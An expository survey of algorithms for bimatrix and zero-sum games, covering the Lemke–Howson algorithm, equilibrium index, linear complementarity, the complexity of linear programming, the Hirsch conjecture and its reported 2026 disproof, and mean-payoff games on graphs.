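The proof doesn't cover polytopes because the polyhedron of multipliers usually has rays as well as vertices. Adding a far-away facet makes the polyhedron bounded, but it turns the rays into vertices on that facet, possibly exponentially many. An algorithm for polytopes could list all of these before reaching any vertex that represents a negative cycle, and still run in time polynomial in the size of its output. Listing only the vertices of a polytope that lie outside a given facet is NP-hard. Whether some algorithm can list all the vertices of every polytope in time polynomial in the size of the output was open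 in 2008 and appears to be still open in late 2026.

Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2008) proved in *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron* that restricting the vertices' coordinates to 0 and 1 doesn't make the vertices of unbounded polyhedra easier to list. With the same restriction, the vertices of bounded polyhedra can be listed efficiently, but Guo (2026) showed in *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* that even approximating their number from the inequalities is NP-hard. Counting can be harder than listing because a listing algorithm is allowed time for each vertex it lists, while a counting algorithm is not. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra supplied the main ideas of a closely related proof.

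Listing vertices efficiently would not be enough to list equilibria efficiently, because a game's polyhedra can have exponentially many vertices even when the game has only one equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a bimatrix game has more than one equilibrium. An algorithm that listed all extreme equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the output could decide this, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

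## The Lemke–Howson algorithm (1964 onwards)

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that finds one equilibrium without listing all the vertices of P and Q. It starts at the pair of origins and walks along edges of the two polytopes until it reaches an equilibrium. It resembles the simplex method, except that labels determine each step instead of an objective function. We assume at first that the m × n game is nondegenerate, so that every vertex of P has exactly m labels and every vertex of Q exactly n.

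### Following the duplicate label

The pair of origins has all m + n labels. The algorithm chooses a label k and drops it, which means moving along the edge that leaves the facet with label k and stays on the other facets containing the vertex. At the far end of the edge the pair picks up a new label. If this is k, the pair is completely labelled again and the algorithm stops. Any other label is now a duplicate, because the vertex in the other polytope already has it. The algorithm drops the duplicate there, picks up another label, and continues, moving alternately in P and Q, with no free choices after the choice of k.

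Suppose we drop label 2 in the running game. We increase x₂ from the origin of P until we reach (0, 1/2, 0), where column 2 becomes a best reply and we pick up label 5. The origin of Q also has label 5, because column 2 is unplayed there, so we increase y₂ until we reach (0, 1/6) and pick up label 3. Dropping label 3 in P leads to (0, 1/8, 1/4), with label 4, and dropping label 4 in Q leads to (1/12, 1/6), where we pick up label 2 and stop. Scaled to probabilities, this is the equilibrium x = (0, 1/3, 2/3), y = (1/3, 2/3).

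The table gives the labels of the two vertices along each of the five possible paths.

| dropped label | labels in P, labels in Q | equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, 45 → 234, 45 → 234, 15 | row 1, column 1 |
| 2 | 123, 45 → 135, 45 → 135, 34 → 145, 34 → 145, 23 | (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | 123, 45 → 124, 45 → 124, 15 → 234, 15 | row 1, column 1 |
| 4 | 123, 45 → 123, 15 → 234, 15 | row 1, column 1 |
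| 5 | 123, 45 → 123, 34 → 124, 34 → 124, 23 → 145, 23 | (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) |

No path from the origins leads to the third equilibrium, x = (2/3, 1/3, 0), y = (2/3, 1/3).

*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) also uses an economic reading of the paths. Suppose player 1 gets a large bonus for playing row 2. Player 1 then plays row 2, and player 2 replies with column 2. Against column 2, row 2 earns 5 and row 3 earns 6, so as the bonus is lowered, player 1 becomes indifferent when it reaches 1. Player 1 moves probability to row 3 until column 1 is as good as column 2 for player 2, which happens at x = (0, 1/3, 2/3). Player 2 then moves probability to column 1, which lets the bonus fall until it reaches 0 at y = (1/3, 2/3). In larger games the bonus may have to rise again along the way.

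### Why the number of equilibria is odd

For a fixed label k, we form a graph whose nodes are the vertex pairs that have every label except possibly k. We link two pairs if one move along an edge leads from one to the other. A pair that lacks k has exactly one duplicate label, which we can drop in P or in Q, so it has two links. A completely labelled pair has one link, because we may drop only k. Since every node has one or two links, the graph consists of separate paths and closed loops, and the ends of the paths are exactly the completely labelled pairs.

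The pair of origins is one end of a path, and the other end of that path is an equilibrium, so the algorithm always finds one. Since each path has two ends, the number of completely labelled pairs is even. All of these pairs except the origins are equilibria, so a nondegenerate bimatrix game has an odd number of equilibria.

This argument proves, without a fixed-point theorem, that an equilibrium exists. In 1971, Joachim Rosenmüller and Robert Wilson extended the algorithm to games with more than two players, using curved surfaces in place of polytopes (Daskalakis 2015, *Lecture 4*). Degenerate games can have an even number of equilibria. For example, if both players earn 1 when they choose row 1 and column 1, and 0 otherwise, the only equilibria are row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2.

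We can also start a path at an equilibrium. In the running game, dropping label 2 at row 1 and column 1 leads in two steps to the equilibrium that no path from the origins reaches. But restarting this way doesn't always find every equilibrium. Take the 3 × 3 game with A = (3 3 0; 4 0 1; 0 4 5) and B = Aᵀ. Dropping any of the six labels at the origins leads to the equilibrium at row 3 and column 3, so every path that starts at this equilibrium leads back to the origins. The other two equilibria, in which both players use (3/4, 1/4, 0) or both use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), connect only to each other. Lloyd Shapley published an example of this kind, due to Wilson, in 1974.

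### The index and the direction of a path

Shapley's sign, or *index*, which is computed using determinants, explains why the algorithm misses some equilibria. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table (a b; c d) is ad − bc. In general, d vectors in d dimensions have a determinant, and swapping two of the vectors changes its sign.

The index of a completely labelled pair is the sign of the determinant formed by outward normal vectors to the m + n facets of P × Q that meet there, in the order of their labels, with the overall sign chosen so that the pair of origins has index −1. Moving along an edge replaces the normal vector of the facet we leave with that of the facet we reach. The first points backwards along the edge and the second forwards, so the determinant changes sign.

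On a path from the origins, we first leave the facet in position k and put the new facet in that position, which makes the sign +. If the new facet has the duplicate label j, we exchange it with the facet in position j. This changes the sign to − and puts the facet that we must leave next into position k. The next move makes the sign + again. When we pick up label k, every facet is in its own position and the sign is +. The two ends of any path therefore have opposite signs. At any pair in the middle, the sign also shows which of the two links leads forwards, so we can find the path's direction without any record of the start.

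*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* gives a formula for the index of an equilibrium with positive payoffs in which each player uses h pure strategies. The index is the sign of (−1)^(h+1) · det A′ · det B′, where A′ and B′ are the parts of the payoff tables with the rows and columns the players use.

- For row 1 and column 1, h = 1 and the determinants are 3 and 1, so the index is +1.
- For x = (2/3, 1/3, 0), y = (2/3, 1/3), the determinants are 9 and 2, and h = 2 reverses the sign, so the index is −1.
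- For x = (0, 1/3, 2/3), y = (1/3, 2/3), they are 12 and −8, so the index is +1.

A path from the origins can end only at an equilibrium of index +1. Every equilibrium of index −1 shares a path with one of index +1, so there is always exactly one more equilibrium of index +1 than of index −1. A pure equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has index +1, because both determinants are single positive payoffs. So a nondegenerate game with two pure equilibria must also have a mixed one.

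### Pivoting on a tableau

A program carries out these moves by algebra. It introduces a variable for the slack of each inequality, which turns the running game into five equations:

- r₁ = 1 − 3y₁ − 3y₂
- r₂ = 1 − 2y₁ − 5y₂
- r₃ = 1 − 6y₂
- s₁ = 1 − x₁ − 4x₃
- s₂ = 1 − 2x₂ − 3x₃

In this system, called the *tableau*, the variables on the right are 0 at the current vertex pair. Each pure strategy has two *complementary* variables, xᵢ and rᵢ for a row or yⱼ and sⱼ for a column. The vertex pair has the strategy's label if at least one of these two variables is 0.

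To drop label 2, we increase x₂ until some variable on the left reaches 0. The *minimum ratio test* finds this variable, which here is s₂, at x₂ = 1/2. We solve the s₂ equation for x₂, which gives x₂ = 1/2 − 3x₃/2 − s₂/2, and substitute this wherever x₂ appears. Since s₂ has just become 0, we next increase its complement, y₂. This rule is called *complementary pivoting*.

| variable increased | values at which others reach 0 | first to reach 0 |
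|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1/2 for s₂ | s₂ |
| y₂ | 1/3 for r₁, 1/5 for r₂, 1/6 for r₃ | r₃ |
| x₃ | 1/3 for x₂, 1/4 for s₁ | s₁ |
| y₁ | 1/6 for r₁, 1/12 for r₂ | r₂ |

The complement of r₂ is x₂, with which we started, so the algorithm stops.

In a degenerate game the ratio test can end in a tie. For example, changing the 3 in the third row of B to a 4 replaces the last equation with s₂ = 1 − 2x₂ − 4x₃. If we drop label 3 and increase x₃, then s₁ and s₂ both reach 0 at x₃ = 1/4. Choosing arbitrarily at each tie could make the algorithm cycle. We can prevent this by replacing the 1s in the equations with 1 + ε, 1 + ε² and so on, for a small ε > 0, which makes the game nondegenerate. With 1 + ε for s₁ and 1 + ε² for s₂, s₂ reaches 0 first, and the path ends at row 3 and column 2. If we exchange the two powers, s₁ reaches 0 first, and the path ends at row 1 and column 1. Both are equilibria of the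 original game, so how we break ties can determine which equilibrium we find.

A program can store the coefficients of 1, ε, ε² and so on instead of choosing a value for ε. It can then compare two limits by the first coefficient in which they differ.

### Linear complementarity problems

Lemke realised that the same pivoting works for a wider class of problems. Given a square table G and a list q, a *linear complementarity problem* (LCP) is to find numbers z ≥ 0 such that w = q + Gz ≥ 0 and, for every i, zᵢ or wᵢ is 0. For a bimatrix game, z contains x and y, w contains the slacks, every entry of q is 1, and G is the negative of the table (0 A; Bᵀ 0). The optimality conditions of a linear program and its dual also form an LCP, in which q contains b and −c.

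When all entries of q are 1, z = 0 is a solution and can serve as the starting point. If q has negative entries, there is no such starting point. In 1965 Lemke therefore added one more variable z₀ and a list d of positive numbers, the *covering vector*:

w = q + d·z₀ + Gz.

With z = 0 and z₀ large enough, no entry of w is negative. The method lowers z₀ until some wᵢ reaches 0, then increases the complement zᵢ, and continues with complementary pivots until z₀ reaches 0. For w = −1 + 2z, it starts with z₀ = 1 and w = 0. Increasing z while w stays 0 gives z₀ = 1 − 2z, which reaches 0 at the solution z = 1/2. For w = −1 − z, the same step gives z₀ = 1 + z, which increases without bound, and the LCP has no solution. With other tables the method can follow such an unbounded ray even though a solution exists, so it is guaranteed to find one only under assumptions about G.

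For games, one can derive the covering vector from any pair of mixed strategies, and that pair is the starting point. *Combining local search techniques and path following for bimatrix games* (2012) notes that this gives infinitely many possible paths, compared with m + n for Lemke–Howson, but that each pivot takes about twice as long. In 1967 Herbert Scarf extended the path-following idea to approximate fixed points of general continuous functions. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) places many later methods in this line.

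### Games in which every path is long

Murty (1978) and Fathi (1979) found LCPs on which Lemke's method takes exponentially many steps, but those LCPs do not come from games. In a game, a long path could also be avoided if another starting label gave a short one. Savani and von Stengel's *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (2006) constructs d × d games, for every even d, in which the path is exponentially long for all 2d labels.

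A long path needs polytopes with many vertices, because a path never returns to a vertex of P or Q after leaving it. Savani and von Stengel (2015) give a short proof in *Unit Vector Games*. If a path came back to a vertex x of P, it would pair x with at least three vertices of Q. All three would have the n − 1 labels, other than k, that x lacks. But n − 1 tight inequalities define a line, which contains at most two vertices of Q.

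The 2006 construction therefore uses dual cyclic polytopes, which have the most vertices possible, for both P and Q. As in von Stengel's games with many equilibria, a string of 0s and 1s shows which of the 2d facets a vertex lies on. Only the order of the labels on Q is different. For d = 4, the facets of P have the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and those of Q have 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7. The path starts at the pair of origins, 11110000 in P and 00001111 in Q. Dropping label 1 changes the string in P to 01111000, which picks up label 5. On Q, label 5 belongs to the sixth facet, and dropping it gives 00011011, which picks up label 4. After 20 steps the path reaches 00001111 in P and 11110000 in Q, the game's only equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies.

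Savani and von Stengel proved that the long paths contain copies of the paths for smaller games. The numbers of vertex pairs on three kinds of segment follow the Fibonacci sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, …, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Increasing d by 2 moves three places along the sequence. The longest path, for label 1, therefore has 5, 21, 89 and 377 vertex pairs for d = 2, 4, 6 and 8, and in each case one fewer step.

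| size of game | steps with the best label | steps with the worst label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 88 |
| 8 × 8 | 40 | 376 |
| 10 × 10 | 68 | 1,596 |
| 12 × 12 | 176 | 6,764 |

The number of steps grows like 2.06ᵈ for the worst choice of dropped label and like 1.43ᵈ, roughly the square root, for the best. A 100 × 100 game of this kind takes more than 10¹⁶ steps whichever label we drop, or about 350 years at a million pivots a second. The 6 × 6 game has whole-number payoffs between −333 and 297. If we reorder the rows of A and keep B the same, it becomes von Stengel's game with 75 equilibria.

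These square games are easy to solve by guessing full supports, because both players use every strategy in equilibrium. To rule this out, Savani and von Stengel extended the construction to d × 2d games, in which player 2 uses only d of the 2d columns. The Lemke–Howson paths remain exponentially long. If the columns are shuffled at random, a search through supports of size d has to test about 0.7 · 1.66ᵈ of them on average, which is tens of billions for d = 50.

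The 2015 paper needs only one dual cyclic polytope. It builds on the exponentially long paths that Walter Morris found on a single polytope in 1994. Morris's examples, when read as symmetric games, have pure equilibria that Lemke–Howson finds in two or three steps. Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky removed this shortcut by giving one player the identity matrix as payoff table, so that player does best by matching the opponent's choice. Savani and von Stengel allow player 1 any payoff table in which each column contains a single 1 and otherwise 0s. Their m × 3m games have 3^(m/2) equilibria, but the lengths of the Lemke–Howson paths grow at least like 1.25ᵐ, and the number of attempts needed when testing supports of size m in random order grows like 3.9ᵐ/√m.

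### Random games

The algorithm does much better on games with random payoffs. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, found that its average number of steps grew roughly as the seventh power of the size of the game. In 7.5 million runs on 20 × 20 games, the most common number of steps was 2, the minimum for reaching a pure equilibrium, but a quarter of the runs took 34 steps or more, and some took over 200.

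They then tried every label on each game and kept the shortest path, which averaged about 2.8 steps and got slightly shorter as the games grew. The lengths of the different paths in a game were only weakly related, so a larger game, with more labels, offers more chances of a short path. This suggested following each label for a fixed number of steps and moving on to the next if no equilibrium was found. The number of steps then grew only linearly, and the program could solve random games well beyond 1000 × 1000, compared with a few hundred strategies per player for the standard version. Restarting doesn't help with the 2006 games, in which every label gives a long path.

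### Finding the same equilibrium by another method

Lemke–Howson paths can be long, but that does not rule out a faster method that finds the equilibrium at the end of a path without following it. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium that Lemke–Howson would return is PSPACE-complete, even if the method may choose the starting label. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lemke–Howson needs little memory because it stores only the current tableau. A fast method for finding one of its equilibria would give fast methods for everything in PSPACE, including all of NP. Checking that a given pair of strategies is an equilibrium is easy, but no one knows a quick way to check that it lies at the end of a path from the origins.

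The proof starts from a graph whose nodes are all strings of n bits. Two small circuits compute the node after and the node before any node, and the task is to find the end of the path that begins at 00…0. Following the path can take exponentially long because the graph has 2ⁿ nodes. Christos Papadimitriou had shown in 1994 that the task is PSPACE-complete. Goldberg and colleagues encode the graph in a game so that lowering the bonus simulates following the path. The bonus could go to any strategy, including one that disturbs the encoding, so they put two copies of the game into a larger one. At least one copy doesn't contain the strategy with the bonus, and the equilibrium's probabilities in that copy give the end of the path. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), finding the solutions that Scarf's algorithm returns is also PSPACE-complete.

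The task becomes easier, as far as anyone knows, if any equilibrium of index +1 will do. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) proves that this version is as hard as any problem in PPADS, the class of search problems that give a node where one directed path begins and ask for a node where some path ends. With Shapley's directions, paths begin at the origins and at equilibria of index −1, and end at equilibria of index +1. If any equilibrium will do, the other starting points also count as answers, and the problem belongs to the class PPAD, which was modelled partly on the Lemke–Howson paths.

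## How fast linear programs can be solved (1972–2026)

A single linear program solves a matrix game, so any time bound for linear programming also applies to matrix games. The simplex method gives no good bound, because it can visit exponentially many vertices, as the Lemke–Howson algorithm can. But other methods for linear programs don't move along edges.

### The Klee–Minty cube

Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can visit every vertex of a polytope. Their examples are distorted cubes. One version in three dimensions is

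maximise 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ subject to z₁ ≤ 5, 4z₁ + z₂ ≤ 25, 8z₁ + 4z₂ + z₃ ≤ 125, and z₁, z₂, z₃ ≥ 0.

Dantzig's rule for choosing an edge is to write the objective in terms of the variables that are 0 at the current vertex and increase the one with the largest coefficient. At the origin this is z₁, which rises to 5. With the slack s₁ = 5 − z₁, the objective becomes 20 − 4s₁ + 2z₂ + z₃, so z₂ increases next. Reaching the optimum takes seven pivots.

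| pivots so far | vertex | objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (5, 0, 0) | 20 |
| 2 | (5, 5, 0) | 30 |
| 3 | (0, 25, 0) | 50 |
| 4 | (0, 25, 25) | 75 |
| 5 | (5, 5, 65) | 95 |
| 6 | (5, 0, 85) | 105 |
| 7 | (0, 0, 125) | 125 |

The first four vertices are the corners of the bottom face, where z₃ = 0. On the top face z₃ = 125 − 8z₁ − 4z₂, so the objective equals 125 − 4z₁ − 2z₂, and the walk visits the corresponding corners in reverse order. Each further dimension doubles the number of vertices visited, so the d-dimensional version takes 2ᵈ − 1 pivots. At a million pivots a second, d = 50 would take about 36 years. In the three-dimensional example, increasing z₃ first would have reached the optimum from the origin in one pivot.

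The problem itself is easy. The scaling of Adler and colleagues turns it into a matrix game, and multiplying the payoffs by 500 gives (25 0 0; 20 10 0; 8 8 4). The 4 is the smallest entry in its row and the largest in its column, so we can see at once that row 3 and column 3 form an equilibrium.

Later researchers built equally bad examples for nearly every well-studied pivot rule. The best general bound, which goes back to Gil Kalai, is for a rule that makes random choices. It is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than 2ᵈ but faster than any polynomial.

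### The ellipsoid method

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs by adapting a method that Soviet mathematicians had developed for convex optimisation. The method searches for a point that satisfies a list of inequalities. This is enough to solve a linear program, since the inequalities behind Dantzig's game describe the optimal z and w.

An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, or in the plane an ellipse. The method works as follows.

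1. Start with a ball so large that it must contain a solution if there is one.
2. Check the centre. If it satisfies all the inequalities, stop.
3. Otherwise take an inequality that the centre violates. Every solution lies on one side of the flat boundary that runs through the centre parallel to this inequality, so discard the other half of the ellipsoid.
4. Find the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half, and go back to step 2.

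Suppose the current ellipse is the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and all solutions have z₁ ≥ 0. The smallest ellipse around the right half of the disc has its centre at (1/3, 0). It extends 2/3 to the left and right of its centre and about 1.155 above and below it, and its area is 77% of the disc's. In d dimensions, 2(d + 1) steps shrink the volume by a factor of at least 2.7.

Let L be the number of bits needed to write down the linear program. If there is a solution, there is one whose coordinates are not much larger than 2ᴸ, which gives the size of the first ball. Khachiyan also loosened each inequality by an amount too small to create a solution where there was none. If the original program has a solution, the solutions of the loosened one fill a region of at least a certain volume, so once the ellipsoid shrinks below that volume, there is no solution. The method needs on the order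 of d²L steps.

Step 3 uses only one violated inequality, so the method never needs the complete list. It needs a *separation oracle*, a procedure that takes a point and either returns an inequality that the point violates or confirms that there is none. The 20-dimensional cross-polytope has 1,048,576 inequalities, ±z₁ ± z₂ ± … ± z₂₀ ≤ 1, one for each choice of signs. To test a point, we add up the absolute values of its 20 coordinates. If the sum exceeds 1, the point violates the inequality whose signs match its coordinates. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed in 1981 that this has many consequences for problems with exponentially many constraints.

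For a matrix game, a separation oracle is a procedure for finding best replies. Given a strategy x of player 1 and a proposed floor f on player 1's expected payoff, the oracle needs to check only the column that gives x the lowest expected payoff, which is player 2's best reply. Suppose player 2 picks a route through a road network and player 1 picks one road to inspect. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads, so the payoff table can be too large to write down. But a shortest-path algorithm, with player 1's probabilities as the lengths of the roads, quickly finds the route least likely to meet the inspector. The ellipsoid method therefore finds an optimal inspection strategy in polynomial time. Solving the smaller game that contains only the routes returned by the oracle then gives an optimal strategy for player 2.

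The ellipsoid method is too slow for everyday use. With 1,000 variables, it may take about 2,000 steps to shrink the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of 2.7, and each step updates a table of a million numbers.

### Interior-point methods

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a polynomial-time method that moves through the interior of the polyhedron and could compete with the simplex method in practice. Many later versions follow a curve through the interior, the *central path*, to the optimum.

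In an equilibrium of an m × n matrix game M, every product xᵢ(u − (My)ᵢ) and yⱼ((Mᵀx)ⱼ − f) is 0, where f is the floor and u the ceiling on the game's value. On the central path, these products all equal the same positive number μ. Adding them up gives u − f = (m + n)μ, so μ is proportional to the gap between the two bounds.

The game with matrix M = (2 0; 1 3) has value 3/2 and optimal strategies x = (1/2, 1/2) and y = (3/4, 1/4). For μ = 0.1, the point on the path is roughly x = (0.44, 0.56), y = (0.74, 0.26), and the bounds on the value are 1.30 and 1.70. For μ = 0.01, the point is roughly x = (0.493, 0.507), y = (0.750, 0.250), and the bounds are 1.48 and 1.52. In each round, the method lowers μ by a fixed proportion and solves a system of linear equations to return close to the path.

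For n variables, this method takes on the order of √n·L rounds, the best bound for any interior-point method according to *ArcLP* (2026). The simplex method is still widely used alongside interior-point methods and newer first-order methods, according to NVIDIA, whose solver cuOpt includes it. The first-order methods need only multiplications by M.

### Weakly and strongly polynomial time

The bounds for both methods contain L, so payoffs with more digits can mean more steps, as well as more work in each step. An algorithm is *weakly polynomial* if its running time is at most a polynomial in L and the numbers of variables and constraints. It is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone, and the values it computes along the way don't become too long. For example, we can solve an equation like 3z = 1 with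 one division, however large the coefficients are, but if we repeatedly halve an interval that contains the solution, we need another step for each further binary digit.

Stephen Smale made finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs the ninth problem on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Éva Tardos had already given one in 1986 for programs in which M has small whole-number entries, however long the numbers in b and c are. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gave one for programs with at most two nonzero entries in each row or in each column. The number of rounds its interior-point method takes depends on how many straight pieces are needed to approximate the central path. A polynomial number is enough for these programs, but others can need exponentially many. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs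 with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still dealt with programs whose central path has a short approximation of this kind.

### The Hirsch conjecture

The simplex method offered another route to Smale's problem. Each pivot uses only ordinary arithmetic, so a pivot rule that always needs only polynomially many pivots would give a strongly polynomial algorithm. Such a rule can exist only if a short walk along edges joins every two vertices. The *diameter* of a polytope is the largest number of edges needed to walk from one vertex to another. A d-dimensional cube has diameter d, since each edge changes one coordinate, and so do the Klee–Minty cubes.

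Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that a d-dimensional polytope with n facets has diameter at most n − d. The d-dimensional cube, with 2d facets, reaches this bound. Francisco Santos's *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) gave the first counterexample, a 43-dimensional polytope with 86 facets. Santos started with a 5-dimensional polytope with 48 facets in which two special vertices are six steps apart, one more than the dimension. He then repeated an operation that adds one dimension, one facet and at least one step between the two vertices. After 38 repetitions they are at least 44 steps apart, while Hirsch's bound is 86 − 43 = 43.

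Counterexamples of this kind exceed Hirsch's bound by only about 5%, which would not have mattered for the simplex method. Attention turned to the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter. Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved a *quasipolynomial* bound in 1992. Quasipolynomial functions, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

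There was some evidence against the conjecture. *Polyhedral graph abstractions and an approach to the Linear Hirsch Conjecture* (2011) constructed graphs with superpolynomial diameter that share several properties with the graphs of polytopes, though they need not come from polytopes. Kalai ran Polymath3, an open online collaboration on the problem, in 2010.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by one of its internal models. OpenAI checked the paper's key claims in the proof-checking language Lean (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). The paper constructs polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets, n. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts points out that this result is much stronger than a disproof required (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture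 is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The number of steps needed between some vertices is superpolynomial even if a single step may lead to any vertex on the same low-dimensional face, like crossing a square side of a cube diagonally. The dimension of these faces may even grow with n, as long as it grows more slowly than every power of n.

This rules out a polynomial simplex method that moves only between exact vertices, whichever rule it uses to choose edges. It also applies to games, because if exactly d facets meet at every vertex of a polytope, we can move one vertex to the origin and write the polytope as the best-response polytope of some game. So some games have polytopes in which no short walk connects certain vertices.

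Practical solvers often *perturb* the program, changing its bounds slightly, and then walk along a nearby polytope with different vertices. In 2025 Huiberts and her coauthors proved that simplex methods with perturbed bounds run in polynomial time. In her view, the disproof shows that perturbation provably makes the simplex method faster. She adds that the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10¹⁹), so it will not come up in applications.

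Short walks between vertices also exist if steps may leave the edges and cross the interior, as long as each step is parallel to what would be an edge for some choice of the limits b. For a polyhedron given by m equations and z ≥ 0, on the order of m² log m such steps are enough to connect any two vertices, but an algorithm still has to find the right directions.

### A strongly polynomial algorithm

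On the same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, which solves Smale's problem. OpenAI checked the key claims of the 58-page paper in Lean too. The algorithm is deterministic, so it makes no random choices. It can't work by walking along the edges of the original polyhedron, because the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has been disproved.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) soon adapted one component, the *extremal-price* construction, to games on graphs. The task is to find d numbers that meet a hidden list of demands, each requiring one of the numbers to be at least, or at most, some whole number between −R and R. The procedure proposes d numbers, called prices, and receives the answer "up" or "down" for each. Only the answer for the demand that the proposal misses by the most has to be correct. If the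 demands are z₁ ≥ 7 and z₂ ≥ 4 and the proposal is (0, 0), the answer for z₁ must be "up", but the answer for z₂ may wrongly be "down".

If there is only one number to find, repeatedly halving an interval solves the problem. With d numbers, the procedure can't determine which answers are reliable, but it still finds numbers that meet all the demands, in time polynomial in d and the number of digits of R. The proof uses a very large pool of "experts", each a guess at a few of the demands.

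Huiberts writes that the two results solve the two big open problems in optimisation and mark "the end of an era". Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, is especially happy about the progress on diameters and reports that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the results.

For an m × n matrix game, the new algorithm finds the exact value and optimal strategies in a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in m and n. Payoffs with more digits make each step slower but don't require more steps. By Adler's reduction from linear programs to matrix games, finding such an algorithm for matrix games alone would also have solved Smale's problem. The new algorithm helps much less with general bimatrix games. For example, the search algorithm EEE solves a linear program on each branch, and the number of branches can still be exponential.

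### Games on graphs

Some zero-sum games have a short description but an enormous payoff table. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski introduced *mean-payoff games*, in which a token moves along the arrows of a directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one of two players, Max or Min, who chooses the arrow when the token is there. Every arrow has a reward that Min pays to Max. The game never ends, and the payoff is the long-run average reward per move. A *turn-based stochastic game* also has random vertices, where chance picks the arrow with fixed probabilities. In *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008), Gurvich and Miltersen treat these games as special cases of Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, in which both players may move at the same time.

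In this small example, Max owns vertex a and Min owns vertex b.

| arrow | chosen by | reward |
|---|---|---|
| a → a | Max | 1 |
| a → b | Max | 0 |
| b → a | Min | 6 |
| b → b | Min | 5 |

If Max always stays at a, the average is 1. If Max goes to b, Min can stay there, for an average of 5, or return to a, for an average of (0 + 6)/2 = 3. Min returns, and the value is 3 from either vertex.

Both players have optimal strategies that always choose the same arrow at the same vertex. So one could write the game as a matrix game with a row for each such strategy of Max and a column for each one of Min. But if each player has 30 vertices with two arrows each, the matrix has more than a billion rows and as many columns, so a fast algorithm for matrix games does not help.

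### One player and two players

A game in which one player makes all the choices is a *Markov decision process*, and a small linear program solves it. The program is easier to explain if later rewards count less, so that a reward t moves from now counts βᵗ times its size, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. For β close enough to 1, the strategies that are optimal with discounting are also optimal for the average reward.

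Let β = 1/2, and suppose Max owns both vertices. The value at a vertex is the larger of the two amounts that its arrows offer:

v_a = max(1 + v_a/2, v_b/2), v_b = max(6 + v_a/2, 5 + v_b/2).

Two inequalities can replace each maximum, as with the ceiling in a matrix game. We minimise v_a + v_b subject to v_a ≥ 1 + v_a/2, v_a ≥ v_b/2, v_b ≥ 6 + v_a/2 and v_b ≥ 5 + v_b/2. The solution is v_a = 5 and v_b = 10, so Max goes to b and stays there.

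If Min owns b, the second equation has a minimum in place of the maximum, and its inequalities reverse: v_b ≤ 6 + v_a/2 and v_b ≤ 5 + v_b/2. The values are now v_a = 4 and v_b = 8. We want v_a as small and v_b as large as their inequalities allow. Maximising v_b − v_a happens to achieve this here, but it fails if we give Min three copies of b, each with the same arrows to and from a. The true values are still 4 and 8, but raising v_a by 2 lets the value of each copy rise by 1, for a net gain of 1 in the objective, so the linear program raises v_a to 8 and the others to 10.

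The correct values are always a vertex of the polyhedron that these inequalities define, so some linear function has its optimum there. But no one knows how to write down this function without first solving the game. The difficulty resembles that of bimatrix games, since at each vertex of the graph one of several inequalities has to hold with equality. For average payoffs, *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues, 2012) likewise describes the values by a system of nonlinear equations, with an auxiliary unknown for each vertex of the graph.

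Linear programming makes it easy to check a solution to a mean-payoff game. Fixing an optimal strategy for Max leaves a one-player game, which we can solve to find how much the strategy guarantees. An optimal strategy for Min proves the opposite bound in the same way. Zwick and Paterson point out in *The Complexity of Mean Payoff Games* that deciding whether the value of a game reaches a given number is therefore in both NP and co-NP, which means that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that are easy to check. Linear programming was also known to have both kinds of proof, through duality, before it was shown in 1979 to be solvable in polynomial time.

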